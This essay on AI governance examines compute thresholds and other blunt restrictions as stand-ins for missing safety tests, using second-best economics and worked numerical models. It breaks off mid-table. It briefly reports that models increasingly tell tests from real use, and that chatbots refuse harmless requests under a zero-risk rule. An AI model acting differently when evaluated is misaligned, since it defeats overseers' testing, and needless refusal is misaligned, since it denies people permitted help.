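# Blunt restrictions as substitutes for missing policy tools in AI governance

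## Direct tools, stand-in rules and what makes a restriction blunt

In AI governance, a blunt restriction is a rule that holds back a broad class of AI work, much of it harmless, because the regulator has no tool that would stop only the dangerous part. For example, a regulator might want to keep dangerous AI models out of use but have no test that separates them from safe ones. If it can learn only how much computing power a developer used to train a model and when the training took place, its rules have to depend on those two facts. It could require developers to get permission to go above a certain amount of computing power, or require every large new model to sit unused for six months after training.

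The regulator's *target* is the outcome it wants, here a lower risk of catastrophe. A *policy tool* is something it can set, such as a tax, a ban, a liability rule or a licence requirement. A tool is *direct* when it acts on the harm itself or on its immediate cause. "No developer may release a model that fails this test" would be a direct tool if the test worked. The economist Jan Tinbergen's rule of thumb is that a policymaker needs at least one tool per target, and this regulator has one too few. It therefore uses a *stand-in rule*, which acts on a *proxy*, something merely correlated with the harm. Here the proxy is computing power. A stand-in rule is a *blunt restriction* if it also stops or burdens a lot of harmless activity.

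Suppose a regulator uses computing power as a proxy for danger. Twenty models exceed its threshold and two of them are dangerous, but the regulator can't know which two. Banning all twenty stops the dangerous models along with eighteen harmless ones, and misses any dangerous model that needed little computing power. If the regulator only asks the twenty developers to report what they are doing, the proxy is just as inaccurate, but the developers of the harmless models lose very little. How blunt a rule is therefore depends on what it does to the people it applies to as well as on how well the proxy tracks the danger.

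Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend that regulators use computing power as a first filter to pick out models for notification and closer study, then base the developer's obligations on the results of that study. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further, advising that an amount of computing power should never set the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead.

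This is good advice for a regulator with a reliable second step, but that step is the missing test. If closer study can't settle whether a model is dangerous, the regulator has only a list of large models and must let them all through or hold them all back. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, considers the case where governments have decided that the risk is unacceptable. Barnett describes an international regime that would use the same proxy to ban all training above a set amount.

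### Models, training and compute

An AI *model* is a computer program that uses patterns learned from data to turn inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. It learns these patterns during *training*, when the developer runs huge numbers of examples through the model and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further rounds then refine the model for particular tasks.

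*Deployment* means putting the finished model to use. A company can deploy a model to customers or internally, for its own work. A rule that covers only sales does not apply to internal deployment.

*Compute* is the computing power that all this takes. It is counted in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 of these operations in a week at its rated speed. Ten thousand of them running for ten weeks would perform about 1.9 × 10^25. That is above the 10^25 FLOP at which extra duties begin under the European Union's AI Act, but below the 10^26 in a 2023 US executive order that the Trump administration revoked in January 2025. Legal lines like these are called *compute thresholds*.

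The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, as the most capable models that exist at a given time, and deliberately sets no fixed amount of compute because the frontier moves. Capability is closer to what a regulator cares about, but it is much harder to write into a law that developers must obey before they have built the model. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts and calculate it easily afterwards. According to Heim and Koessler, an outsider such as the company renting out the chips can also confirm the figure without learning the developer's secrets. They accept that direct estimates of risk or capability would be better proxies, and that compute is a crude indicator of what a model can do and a cruder one of the harm it might cause, but they argue for using compute because regulators can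 actually obtain the figure.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the rules in the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

A regulator has reason to step in because much of the damage would be an *external harm*, one that falls on people other than the developer. A company deciding whether to release a model considers its own revenue and perhaps its reputation. It has little reason to consider a stranger's losses from a cyberattack that the model made easier, unless the law makes it pay for them. A liability rule that made developers pay for catastrophes would be another direct tool. It would change their incentives without requiring the regulator to judge the model. This tool is also missing, though for quite different reasons than the test.

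### Where on the supply chain a rule sits

Our imagined regulator can also choose whom to regulate. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Law and AI, traces the path from chip to harm through seven groups. Chip companies design and make the hardware. Cloud providers put it in data centres and rent it out. Developers train models on it, using data from data suppliers. Deployers build those models into products, and users use them, sometimes through online marketplaces or social networks. One company can belong to several groups. Google, for example, is a cloud provider, a data supplier, a developer and a deployer.

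Curl and Rozenshtein observe that rules placed further up this chain are blunter. In their examples, one for each link, the amount of harmless activity a rule affects tends to shrink further down the chain.

| Link | Example of a rule | Harmless activity in its path |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Export controls on advanced AI chips | Medical research and climate modelling |
| Cloud providers | A government licence for training runs above a set amount of compute | Every large run, whatever the model is for |
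| Data suppliers | California's Delete Act, under which residents can have data brokers erase their personal data | Any useful model that would have learned from the data |
| Developers | Standard safety tests before release | Good uses of the model, which wait along with the bad |
| Deployers | Illinois's ban on AI therapy chatbots | Therapy chatbots that help people |
| Marketplaces and other platforms | Identity checks on buyers of certain chemicals | Honest buyers of the same chemicals |
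| Users | Criminal penalties for AI-made intimate images of people who did not consent | Almost none |

Upstream rules are blunt because regulators lack information about use. When a chip leaves the factory, nobody knows what it will compute, so a regulator acting at that point can't separate good uses from bad. Knowing the model helps only partly, because the ability that produces a convincing phishing email also produces ordinary marketing copy. The deployer and the user know what the output is for. An upstream rule blocks fewer good uses when the output is harmful no matter who asks for it, but Curl and Rozenshtein think such cases are rare.

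A restriction at the top of the supply chain is less precise than a rule about uses, but it reaches more users. To enforce a rule about uses, someone has to monitor billions of them, and some of the worst users are anonymous or abroad. The top of the chain has very few firms to monitor. According to the primer, Nvidia has 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies all of the extreme ultraviolet machines that the leading factories use to print them.

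For catastrophic harms, governments have a further reason to act early in the chain. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government that acts before training has to watch a modest number of very large data centres, rather than every small cluster that might hold a copy of the model.

Rules further upstream tend to be blunter, but the primer's own examples include exceptions. The Illinois ban applies far downstream and is still fairly blunt within its field, since it removes good therapy chatbots along with bad ones. The 2023 executive order required owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity. That rule applied about as far upstream as a rule can, but it didn't prohibit any activity.

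### Three ways a tool can be missing

A policy tool can be missing because nobody knows how to make it, because somebody could make it but hasn't, or because it exists but isn't used for political reasons. People who argue about blunt restrictions often don't distinguish these cases, though they have different implications for how long a restriction should stay in place as a substitute.

A reliable test for dangerous models is so far technically impossible. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Nobody can reliably predict when a working test will exist, so a fixed expiry date for a stand-in rule would be a guess. It makes more sense for the rule to end once a working test exists, with regular reviews in case that never happens. The regulator should also assume that it may have to accept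 the rule's drawbacks for a long time.

Other tools are possible but have not been built. Ansari rates twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-step scale, from those that governments could use today to the purely speculative. A tamper-resistant meter on each chip, which would count the operations the chip performs, falls between these extremes. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters for debugging, but someone with access to the chip's built-in software can get at them. No working prototype of the secure version exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would then take about four more years before enough of the new chips were in service.

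Strictly speaking, such a meter would measure the proxy rather than the danger itself. But a stand-in rule can also lack tools it needs, and until the meters exist, this one has to rely on the developer's word. A government can set a timetable for ending that interim arrangement by paying to develop the meters and letting the arrangement lapse once they are in place, in roughly five and a half to eight years.

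The interim rule might no longer work by then. Barnett collects estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, the compute needed would fall about 400-fold in five and a half years, so a compute threshold that nobody updated would miss models far more capable than the ones it was written for.

A tool can also exist in some countries but not in others. The World Internet Conference assessed the readiness of 24 countries to govern frontier AI, using information up to August 2026. Most had reasonable institutions, but most were weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. A regulator in one of the weaker countries may need a stand-in for a tool that regulators elsewhere already use.

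Carbon pricing is the standard example of a policy tool that politics blocks. Knittel (2021) notes that economists agree it is the core of the cheapest way to cut emissions, but that voters dislike it, certainly at the prices economic theory recommends. Such political limits, "if binding", may justify "second-best" policies, meaning the best that remain when the ideal tool is unavailable. Bennear and Stavins (2007) likewise argue in *Second-best theory and the use of multiple policy instruments* that outside constraints, often political ones, can justify combining several imperfect tools.

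Data centre inspection is a similar case in AI. Ansari classes physical inspection as something governments could do now, but Barnett warns that states may refuse to admit inspectors, especially to military sites.

Engineers can't shorten this kind of delay. The obstacle might vanish within a month of a serious accident or last for decades, so a substitute needs frequent review, and a draft of the direct tool should be kept ready. Knittel's condition "if binding" matters because a politician who simply dislikes the direct tool has reason to call it impossible, and a substitute that looks adequate lets everyone avoid arguing over the better tool.

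Some tools are missing in more than one of these ways. Remote disablement, in which a chip slows or stops unless an authority keeps renewing its licence, still needs technical development, but research funding would remove only part of the obstacle. Ansari calls the main objection "political, not technical", because many states would refuse to let anyone else control whether their chips run.

### What to compare a substitute with

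Judging when a regulator without a direct tool is justified in using a blunt restriction instead requires the right comparison. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the nirvana approach to policy, which compares an ideal with an imperfect existing arrangement. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes his alternative, a choice "between alternative real institutional arrangements". According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, he was criticising a fellow economist, Kenneth Arrow, for taking the nirvana view.

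Comparing a policy with an unavailable ideal can favour either side of the AI debate. Every compute threshold looks foolish compared with a perfect safety test, just as every unregulated market looks reckless if the alternative is a perfectly informed regulator. Neither is available, so a blunt restriction has to be judged against the real alternatives.

One alternative to a proposed restriction is to do nothing, which leaves existing law, the developers' own precautions and whatever harm gets past them. Another is to use a different substitute, perhaps a reporting duty instead of a ban, or a rule at a lower link of the chain. The regulator can also wait for the direct tool, which differs from doing nothing because the regulator intends to act when the tool arrives and can help build it in the meantime.

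Waiting is the hardest of the three to evaluate. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Barnett is much more worried about delay. He lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, six as difficult to reverse, including society's growing dependence on AI, and four as reversible. These are one researcher's judgements, in a paper that urges governments to act soon, and he doesn't put probabilities on them. If the regulator with no test decides to wait, it is assuming that the delay will do little harm. That is true if the test is a year away and no model released in that year could do permanent damage, but the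 regulator has no way of knowing either of those things.

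## Tinbergen's rule and the theory of the second best

Tinbergen's rule of one tool per target comes from counting equations. Economists usually take a policy as given and work out its effects on prices, employment and so on. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, instead treated the outcomes the government wants as the known quantities and the settings of its tools as the unknowns.

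In the simplest version, each tool moves each target in proportion to how much of the tool the government uses. With two targets (y₁ and y₂) and two tools (x₁ and x₂), the government has to solve

y₁ = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂

y₂ = a₂₁x₁ + a₂₂x₂

where a₁₂, for example, is the effect of one unit of the second tool on the first target. In general, n targets give n equations. A government with fewer than n tools has fewer unknowns than equations, and only luck will give it a setting that satisfies them all. Tinbergen's word for a policy that no setting can satisfy is "inconsistent". If too many settings work, the policy is "indeterminate", and the government has to specify more exactly what it wants.

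Suppose a regulator wants to cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 8 points (the units are arbitrary) while giving up 2 points of AI's benefits. Its only tool is a pause on training, and each month of pause reduces risk by 2 points and benefits by 1. No length of pause meets both targets. A four-month pause cuts risk by 8 points but gives up 4 points of benefits, and a two-month pause gives up 2 points of benefits but cuts risk by only 4.

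Now give the regulator a second tool, funding for safety research. Each unit of funding cuts risk by 3 and costs 0.5. With x months of pause and z units of funding, the equations are

2x + 3z = 8

x + 0.5z = 2

The second equation gives x = 2 − 0.5z. Putting that into the first gives 4 + 2z = 8, so z = 2 and x = 1. One month of pause and two units of funding meet both targets.

A second tool doesn't always help. Suppose the regulator had added a limit on new data centres instead, and each unit of it cut risk by 4 and cost 2. One unit then has the same effect as two months of pause, so cutting risk by 8 costs 4 whatever mix of the two the regulator uses. Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011), in *The theory of economic policy*, give the full condition, which is that the government needs at least as many tools as targets and the tools must be linearly independent, meaning that no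 combination of the others reproduces the effects of any one of them. Two tools are independent if a₁₁a₂₂ − a₁₂a₂₁ is not zero. It is −2 for the pause and the funding, and 0 for the pause and the data centre limit. Several ways of slowing down training may therefore give a regulator less control than the same number of independent tools would.

Tinbergen's targets are exact values, but a real regulator would be happy to give up less than 2. Funding alone would then be enough, since the regulator could cut risk by 8 with 2.67 units of funding and give up only 1.33, with no reason to pause anything. The pause becomes useful again if funding is limited, for example because there are only enough safety researchers to absorb two units. With those two units, the regulator cuts risk by 6 and gives up 1, and a one-month pause cuts risk by the remaining 2.

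A regulator that has only the pause can still choose the least bad length. Acocella and colleagues credit this approach to the economist Henri Theil, whose policymaker minimises a measure of loss instead of trying to hit every target. If the loss is the sum of the squared misses, the best pause lasts 3.6 months. It cuts risk by 7.2 and costs 3.6, so it misses both targets. If the regulator weights the squared miss on cost four times as heavily as the one on risk, the best pause is three months. With two independent tools, the regulator could have hit both targets without deciding how much weight to give each.

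This reasoning assumes that the tools' effects stay fixed. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas objected that people anticipate policy and change what they do. Developers who expect a pause might rush to finish a larger model first, so a month of pause would no longer cut risk by 2. Acocella and colleagues reply that private actors can't generally cancel a policy completely and wouldn't try to. If so, the pause would be weaker than planned but still of some use.

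### Which tool for which target

A government with enough tools has a solution available, but it still has to find it. Mundell (1962), in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, showed how it could fail to do so. His example is a country with a fixed exchange rate that wants full employment without inflation and also wants the money flowing in from abroad to match the money flowing out. Its two tools are the interest rate and the government budget, and each affects both targets.

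Suppose the country has full employment but too much money is flowing out. If the government raises taxes to correct this, people spend less on imports but also less at home, which puts jobs at risk. The central bank then cuts interest rates to protect employment. Lower rates lead investors to move money abroad, and the outflow becomes larger than it was at the start. Each round takes the country further from where it wants to be. If the central bank instead raises interest rates to attract money from abroad and the government cuts taxes to protect employment, some of the outflow resumes, but it is smaller than before, and both problems shrink over repeated rounds.

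Mundell concluded that governments should pair each policy with the objective it influences most in relative terms. In the AI example, safety funding cuts risk by six units per unit of cost, while a pause cuts it by only two. Governments should therefore adjust funding to meet the risk target and the length of the pause to meet the cost target.

A regulator could easily do the opposite. Suppose one office sets the length of the pause to meet the risk target, and another sets the funding to stay within the cost target. They start close to the solution, with 1.2 months of pause and 1.6 units of funding. The cost is exactly 2, but risk falls by only 7.2, so the first office lengthens the pause to 1.6 months. This raises the cost to 2.4, so the second office cuts funding to 0.8 units to return the cost to 2. Risk reduction drops to 5.6, so the first office lengthens the pause to 2.8 months. The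 second office then cuts funding to zero, and the pause ends up at four months. The cost is now 4, the same as if the regulator had used only the pause. If the offices swap targets and start from the same point, the pause shortens to 1.07 and then 1.02 months, and funding approaches two units.

### When the effect of a tool is uncertain

Nobody knows how much a month of pause would cut the risk of catastrophe. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, found that the best policy differs significantly when the government is unsure how people and markets will respond to its tools. His standard case for caution fits in one line of algebra. Let each month of pause cut risk by m on average, with a standard deviation of s, and let the target be T. The expected squared miss from a pause of x months is (mx − T)² + s²x², which is smallest at

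x = mT / (m² + s²)

With m = 2, s = 1 and T = 8, the best pause is 3.2 months, even if the regulator ignores its cost. A regulator certain of the effect would choose four months. A longer pause increases both the average effect and the uncertainty about it, so the regulator aims slightly below its target.

This result assumes that an overshoot is as bad as a shortfall of the same size. That may be roughly right for inflation, but it's doubtful for catastrophic risk, where the only harm in cutting risk by more than planned is that the restriction was stricter than necessary. If a shortfall is much worse than an overshoot, uncertainty about the tool's effect can justify a longer pause.

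Uncertainty also gives a duplicate tool some value. Suppose the regulator has two tools with the same average effect on risk, but the errors in its estimates are unrelated. Using about 1.8 units of each brings the expected squared miss down from 12.8 to 7.1, because the two tools are unlikely to disappoint together. (Whether to fix a price or a quantity under uncertainty is a separate problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1974.)

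### The theorem of the second best

Tinbergen's regulator misses a target when it lacks a tool. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956 that a missing tool can also change the right setting for all the remaining tools.

In economics, the *first best* is the best outcome achievable with every tool available. It requires a list of conditions to hold, such as the price of each good equaling the cost of producing one more unit of it. According to the theory of the second best, when one of these conditions cannot be met, reaching the best outcome still available, the *second best*, usually requires departing from the others too.

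To see why, let F(x₁, …, xₙ) be welfare as a function of the amounts of n goods, and let Φ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describe the combinations that the economy can produce. Write Fᵢ for the extra welfare from a little more of good i, and Φᵢ for the extra resources it takes. Maximising F gives the first-best conditions

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ for every good i,

so that the value of each good, relative to good n, equals its relative cost. Now suppose that a monopoly which nobody can remove forces F₁/Fₙ = kΦ₁/Φₙ, where k is not 1. Maximising F again, with this extra constraint, gives

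Fᵢ/Fₙ = (pΦᵢ + qCᵢ) / (pΦₙ + qCₙ)

Here p and q are Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much the production limit and the new constraint matter at the margin. Cᵢ measures how a little more of good i would affect the new constraint. The old condition for good i holds again only if the C terms are zero or happen to cancel out. These terms depend on how the goods interact, for example whether people buy more or less of good 1 when they have more of good i, and in general even their signs are unknown.

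Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, recalls that the idea came to him while he was reading about customs unions. He gives the example of a small country that produces one good and imports two others. He asks what duty the country should put on the first import if it can't change its duty on the second.

- If people tend to consume the first import together with the home-made good, the duty should be higher than the fixed one.
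- If it is a substitute for both other goods, the duty should be above zero but lower than the fixed one.
- If people tend to consume it together with the second import, the government should subsidise it.

In the first best, the duty would be zero. With one fixed duty in place, the best rate for the other is nonzero in all three cases, and it is sometimes a subsidy rather than a tax.

The theorem has an exception when two parts of an economy don't affect each other, because a fault in one then gives no reason to depart from the ideal rules in the other. Lipsey accepts this but knows of few, if any, real cases. He also says the theorem doesn't assume a benevolent government, since it concerns the results of policies, whatever the motives behind them.

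The theory of the second best also gives regulators no general procedure for choosing policies. Lipsey lists nine broad kinds of obstacle to the first best, including market power, missing information and harm to outsiders, before turning to new technology. Nobody has a model that contains them all, so the second best for a whole economy can't be calculated. He recommends piecemeal improvements in particular settings, based on theory, evidence and a good deal of judgement.

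So critics and supporters of a compute threshold both have to explain how it interacts with the other problems in an already distorted market. It isn't enough for critics to show that the threshold distorts the market, or for supporters to point to a market failure.

### Taxing a polluting monopolist

The economist James Buchanan gave the best-known example of such an interaction in 1969. When a factory's pollution harms its neighbours, the textbook remedy is a tax equal to the harm. Buchanan pointed out that the tax can make things worse if the factory is a monopoly.

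Suppose buyers will pay P = 10 − Q for the last of Q units, and each unit costs 2 to make and causes 3 of harm to outsiders. Welfare is the value to buyers minus both costs, or 5Q − Q²/2, which is greatest at Q = 5. Competing firms sell until the price falls to their production cost, so they produce 8. Selling more lowers the price of every unit, so a monopolist's extra revenue from one more unit is 10 − 2Q. It stops when this equals its production cost, at Q = 4.

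| Market | Output without tax | Welfare without tax | Output with a tax of 3 | Welfare with a tax of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 8 | 8 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Monopoly | 4 | 12 | 2.5 | 9.4 |

Under competition, the tax reduces output to the ideal level. The monopolist was already producing slightly too little, and the tax cuts its output further. To get it to produce 5 units, the government would have to subsidize it by 2 per unit, even though it pollutes.

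Parts of the AI industry are highly concentrated, especially chip design, which Nvidia dominates. If a dominant firm already keeps supply low to hold up its prices, a restriction may cut a supply that is already too small. Whether the supply is too small depends on the size of the harm. With the same demand and production cost, the monopolist produces too little only while the harm is below 4 per unit. Once the harm exceeds about 5.3, even a tax equal to the full harm raises welfare. At a harm of 7, this tax raises welfare from −4 to about 0.4. Market power is therefore a serious objection to restrictions aimed at moderate harms, but a weak one if the expected harm from a catastrophe is very large.

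The example also assumes that harm rises with output, as it does for AI harms such as fraud. That assumption fits badly if the danger comes from one model that thieves copy or its developer fails to control, because charging customers more for access does little to prevent either. Having few firms also doesn't guarantee that they restrict output, because a handful of developers racing for customers may behave much more like Buchanan's competitors than his monopolist.

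A restriction can also create the monopoly. If the cost of complying with the tax drove out every firm but one, welfare would be 9.4 instead of 12.5. That is still higher than the 8 of an untaxed competitive market, but about two-thirds of the gain from the tax would be lost.

### Controlling deployment but not defences

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, April 2026) applies second-best reasoning to AI. A firm decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it from attackers. A breach also harms outsiders, such as customers and business partners, and the firm doesn't pay for that harm. The regulator can control deployment, but the firm still chooses its own defences.

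| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | How widely the firm deploys AI |
| d | How much it spends on defence |
| θ | How capable the AI is |
| λ | How severe the firm's losses from a breach are |
| μ | How ready the organisation is to make good use of AI |
| e | Harm to outsiders for each unit of the firm's own loss |

The firm's profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

The first two terms are the gains from using AI, minus the growing cost of fitting it into the business. The fraction α/(α + d) is the probability of a breach, and λαθ is the damage if one happens. Choi assumes that capability increases the damage because firms give more capable systems wider access to data and more authority to act before they have the controls to contain them.

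The firm increases its defences until one more unit of spending saves it exactly one unit of expected loss. If λθ is greater than 1, this happens at d = α(√(λθ) − 1), and the probability of a breach is then 1/√(λθ). Deployment has cancelled out. A firm that deploys half as much AI also spends half as much protecting it, and each deployment is as easy to breach as before. Left alone, the firm chooses

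α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

A regulator that controlled both deployment and defence would treat harm to outsiders as if it were the firm's own. It would replace λ with (1 + e)λ and choose

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√((1 + e)λθ)

A regulator that controls only deployment has to accept the firm's weaker defences. Its best choice, the second-best level, is

α = θ + μ + 1 − (2 + e)√(λθ)

or zero if this is negative. The first formula for the regulator exceeds the second by (√(1 + e) − 1)² × √(λθ), provided neither is negative. This is the extra deployment that society gives up because the regulator can't reach the defences.

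Choi illustrates the model with four industries. For financial services, he sets θ and μ at 2, λ at 1.25 and e at 1. The firm would choose a deployment level of 1.84, and a regulator with only one tool would allow 0.26. The rest of the table below follows from his formulas.

| Financial services | Deployment | Defence per unit of deployment | Breach probability | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 1.84 | 0.58 | 0.63 | −1.22 |
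| Control of deployment only | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Control of both | 0.53 | 1.24 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Ideal deployment, firm's own defences | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 | −0.004 |
| Ban | 0 | – | – | 0 |

Controlling only deployment is blunter because it limits how much AI is used without making it safer. Controlling safety as well lowers the probability of a breach from 0.63 to 0.45, which makes twice as much deployment worthwhile.

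The fourth row illustrates the theorem of the second best. A deployment level of 0.53 is ideal if the defences are ideal too. If the regulator sets that level while the firm keeps its own defences, society is slightly worse off than under a complete ban. A regulator that can't control the defences should aim for about half the ideal level of deployment.

But the blunt tool here achieves about 92% of the welfare gain that joint control would bring over no regulation, mostly by preventing deployment that would do more harm than good. That share depends heavily on the numbers used.

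The best cap can also fall as AI becomes more capable, even while the firm wants to deploy more. In this example, the firm's gains grow faster than its own security costs, but the regulator has to count the harm to outsiders as well. The regulator should therefore tighten the cap until capability (θ) reaches about 2.8, and loosen it as capability improves beyond that point.

Choi calls deployment caps "fallback instruments" and prefers rules on containment. A regulator could require firms to separate their data, give each AI system only the access it needs and keep records of what it is authorised to do. These measures lower λ, the damage from a breach. A rule that only made firms spend more on security might not lower λ, because it would raise d.

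The model covers a single period, a single firm and attackers who don't adapt. Choi derives λ from average breach costs in each industry and assumes the values of e, so the figures are illustrations, not estimates. They also concern ordinary cyberattacks, whereas a catastrophe could do far more harm to outsiders than to the firm, which would make e much larger. Permitted deployment falls to zero in the formulas when e is large enough. It is already zero for health care, with λ at 2 and e at 1.5, even when the regulator has both tools.

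### How well one tool can replace another

The cost of having too few policy tools has been measured better in climate policy. *More birds than stones* (Fischer, Hübler and Schenker, 2021) studies the European electricity sector, where carbon emissions are only one of several market failures. Consumers also undervalue energy efficiency, and companies invest too little in new technology because others can learn from their work for free. In a model fitted to European data, meeting the EU's emissions target with a carbon price alone cost about 30% more than meeting it with a full set of policies.

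Some of the missing tools had better substitutes than others. Without the ideal subsidies for energy efficiency, a tax on electricity could recover almost 40% of the extra cost, because it also encourages consumers to use less power. The failure in research was the largest source of extra cost and the hardest to correct indirectly. Even subsidies that helped companies learn by building more low-carbon equipment were a poor replacement for direct support for research.

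These figures don't apply to AI, but the reason for them might. A substitute works better when it acts on nearly the same decision as the missing tool. If firms deploy AI too widely, a limit on deployment is a close substitute. But if firms do too little safety research because rivals would share the benefits, the same limit gives them little reason to do more.

### The danger of assuming an ideal regulator

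Choi's regulator lacks one policy tool but is otherwise idealized. It knows how severe breaches are and how much they harm outsiders, and it can set the level of deployment precisely. Demsetz warned against comparing real institutions with ideal ones, and his warning applies to this regulator as much as to an ideal market.

In *Nirvana AI Governance*, Zhang (2025) finds that current proposals for AI policy make the three mistakes that Demsetz identified. One is to assume that the grass is greener on the other side, as when some researchers point to AI companies' profit motive and conclude that the government should license or audit their models. Zhang objects that they must still show that the government would do better, given its limited expertise, poor information and slow reactions. Demanding human oversight because AI makes mistakes is a similar error if nobody checks whether humans make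 fewer.

The second mistake Demsetz identifies is to expect a free lunch, a benefit that requires giving nothing up. Zhang's example is a Chinese rule on generative AI that forbids so much content that it amounts to a zero-risk standard. Companies respond by making their chatbots refuse harmless requests, and the public loses useful answers. The third mistake is to suppose that people could be different from how they are. Zhang argues that some rules make this mistake by requiring AI to explain its decisions more fully than any human expert can.

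Zhang criticises the reasoning behind these proposals without claiming that any particular proposal is wrong. One way to test a proposal is to assume that the regulator can misjudge the harm. Suppose Choi's regulator believes that the harm, e, is 1 in financial services and caps deployment at 0.26, but the true value is 0.5. The best cap would have been 1.05. The regulator's cap is as far below that as the firm's own choice of 1.84 is above it, and welfare is the same under both. If the true harm is less than half of what the regulator believes, society would have been better off with no cap. If the regulator has underestimated the harm, its cap is too loose but still much better than none.

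The case for a blunt restriction can therefore still hold despite quite large errors in the estimate of the harm, provided the estimate is no more than twice the true harm. The factor of two comes from this model, where welfare falls equally on both sides of the best cap.

Zhang argues that competition makes companies reduce risks on their own, especially when users can see the improvement. This argument is weaker for harm to strangers, which is the kind of harm that justified regulation. Customers notice when a chatbot gives wrong answers, but they have much less reason to notice, or pay for, protection for other people. Someone who relies on self-regulation here has to show that real companies provide that protection, just as a supporter of licences has to show that a real agency would.

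### Advice for a regulator that knows very little

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defended simple rules against the theorem of the second best. In *Towards a Theory of Third-Best*, first published in 1977, he argued that complicated second-best rules aren't feasible given the costs of information and administration. A government often can't tell whether a fault elsewhere means it should set a tool above or below the level the ideal rule sets. Ng called this "informational poverty" and advised governments in that position to follow the ideal rule.

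His argument depends on losses growing faster and faster as a tool moves away from its best setting. Suppose the ideal rule sets a tool at 0, a fault elsewhere has moved the best setting to either 2 or −2 with equal probability, and the loss is the square of the distance from the best setting. Staying at 0 gives a certain loss of 4. Moving to 1 gives a loss of either 1 or 9, which averages 5. Moving to −1 gives the same average, so a guess in either direction makes the expected loss larger.

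Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, accepts Ng's logic but says that it supports a different conclusion. Ng assumes that the government starts at the ideal rule, but real governments start elsewhere, with many faults already in place. The same argument then implies that they should stay where they are. Moving to the ideal rule can do real damage. Lipsey works through an economy with three equally important goods and a fixed 10% tax on one of them. If a second good also carries a tax of up to 9.6%, removing that tax lowers welfare. With a fixed tax of 100%, removing a second tax of up to 61% lowers welfare.

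Lipsey also doubts that losses always keep accelerating. A tax on peanuts can do no further damage once nobody buys peanuts, so the loss curve must eventually flatten. Without Ng's assumption about the curve's shape, Lipsey finds no general case for any policy, including leaving things as they are.

Ng replied in *Theory of Third Best* that his theory holds if governments interpret and apply it correctly, and that he had never tried to refute the general second-best result. In *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, Lipsey and Ng agreed that both theories are formally correct, but Lipsey still thought Ng's advice applied only where the ideal rule was already in force.

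For AI, the ideal rule would hold developers responsible for the harm they cause and leave harmless work alone. A regulator without a safety test or an adequate liability rule can't apply the first half. If it applies only the second half, by leaving all work alone, it follows half of an ideal rule, which Lipsey and Lancaster warned against. Lipsey doesn't recommend the status quo as a general rule, and for AI the status quo would be hard to keep anyway, because even if the law stays the same, the models it governs become more capable every few months.

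Ng's argument applies only when a regulator can't tell which direction is better, and often it can. If harm to outsiders is the only serious fault in a market, firms do too much of the harmful activity, and a small enough restriction is an improvement even if the regulator doesn't know how far to go. Buchanan's monopolist shows how a second fault can reverse which direction is better. Before imposing a blunt restriction, the regulator should therefore check whether anything already holds the activity back and whether the restriction might push it towards less careful developers.

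## How much of the ideal gain a proxy achieves

Whether a restriction does more good than harm depends partly on how many of the models it stops are harmless. Suppose a share q of the models that a rule stops is dangerous. Stopping a dangerous model gains H, and stopping a harmless one loses B, the benefit people would have had from it. The average gain per model stopped is qH − (1 − q)B, which is positive when

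q > B/(B + H)

If H is 20 and B is 1, the rule breaks even when 1 in 21 (about 4.8%) of the models it stops is dangerous.

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit it to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer and apply it where no further test is available, which is also the regulator's position. (Their letters are the other way round, with B for the benefit of treating the sick and H for the harm of treating the healthy.)

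They also warn against applying the same discount twice. "Dangerous" could mean that a model can cause a catastrophe or that it will. If only one in ten of the models that can cause a catastrophe would ever do so, the regulator has to divide either q or H by ten, but not both.

### An example with 200 models

Suppose developers are about to release 200 models, 10 of them dangerous, with H = 20 and B = 1. The last column of the table gives the value of H at which each rule would break even.

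| Rule | Models stopped | Dangerous models among them | Gain | Break-even H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 10 | 10 | 200 | 0 |
| Compute threshold | 40 | 8 | 128 | 4 |
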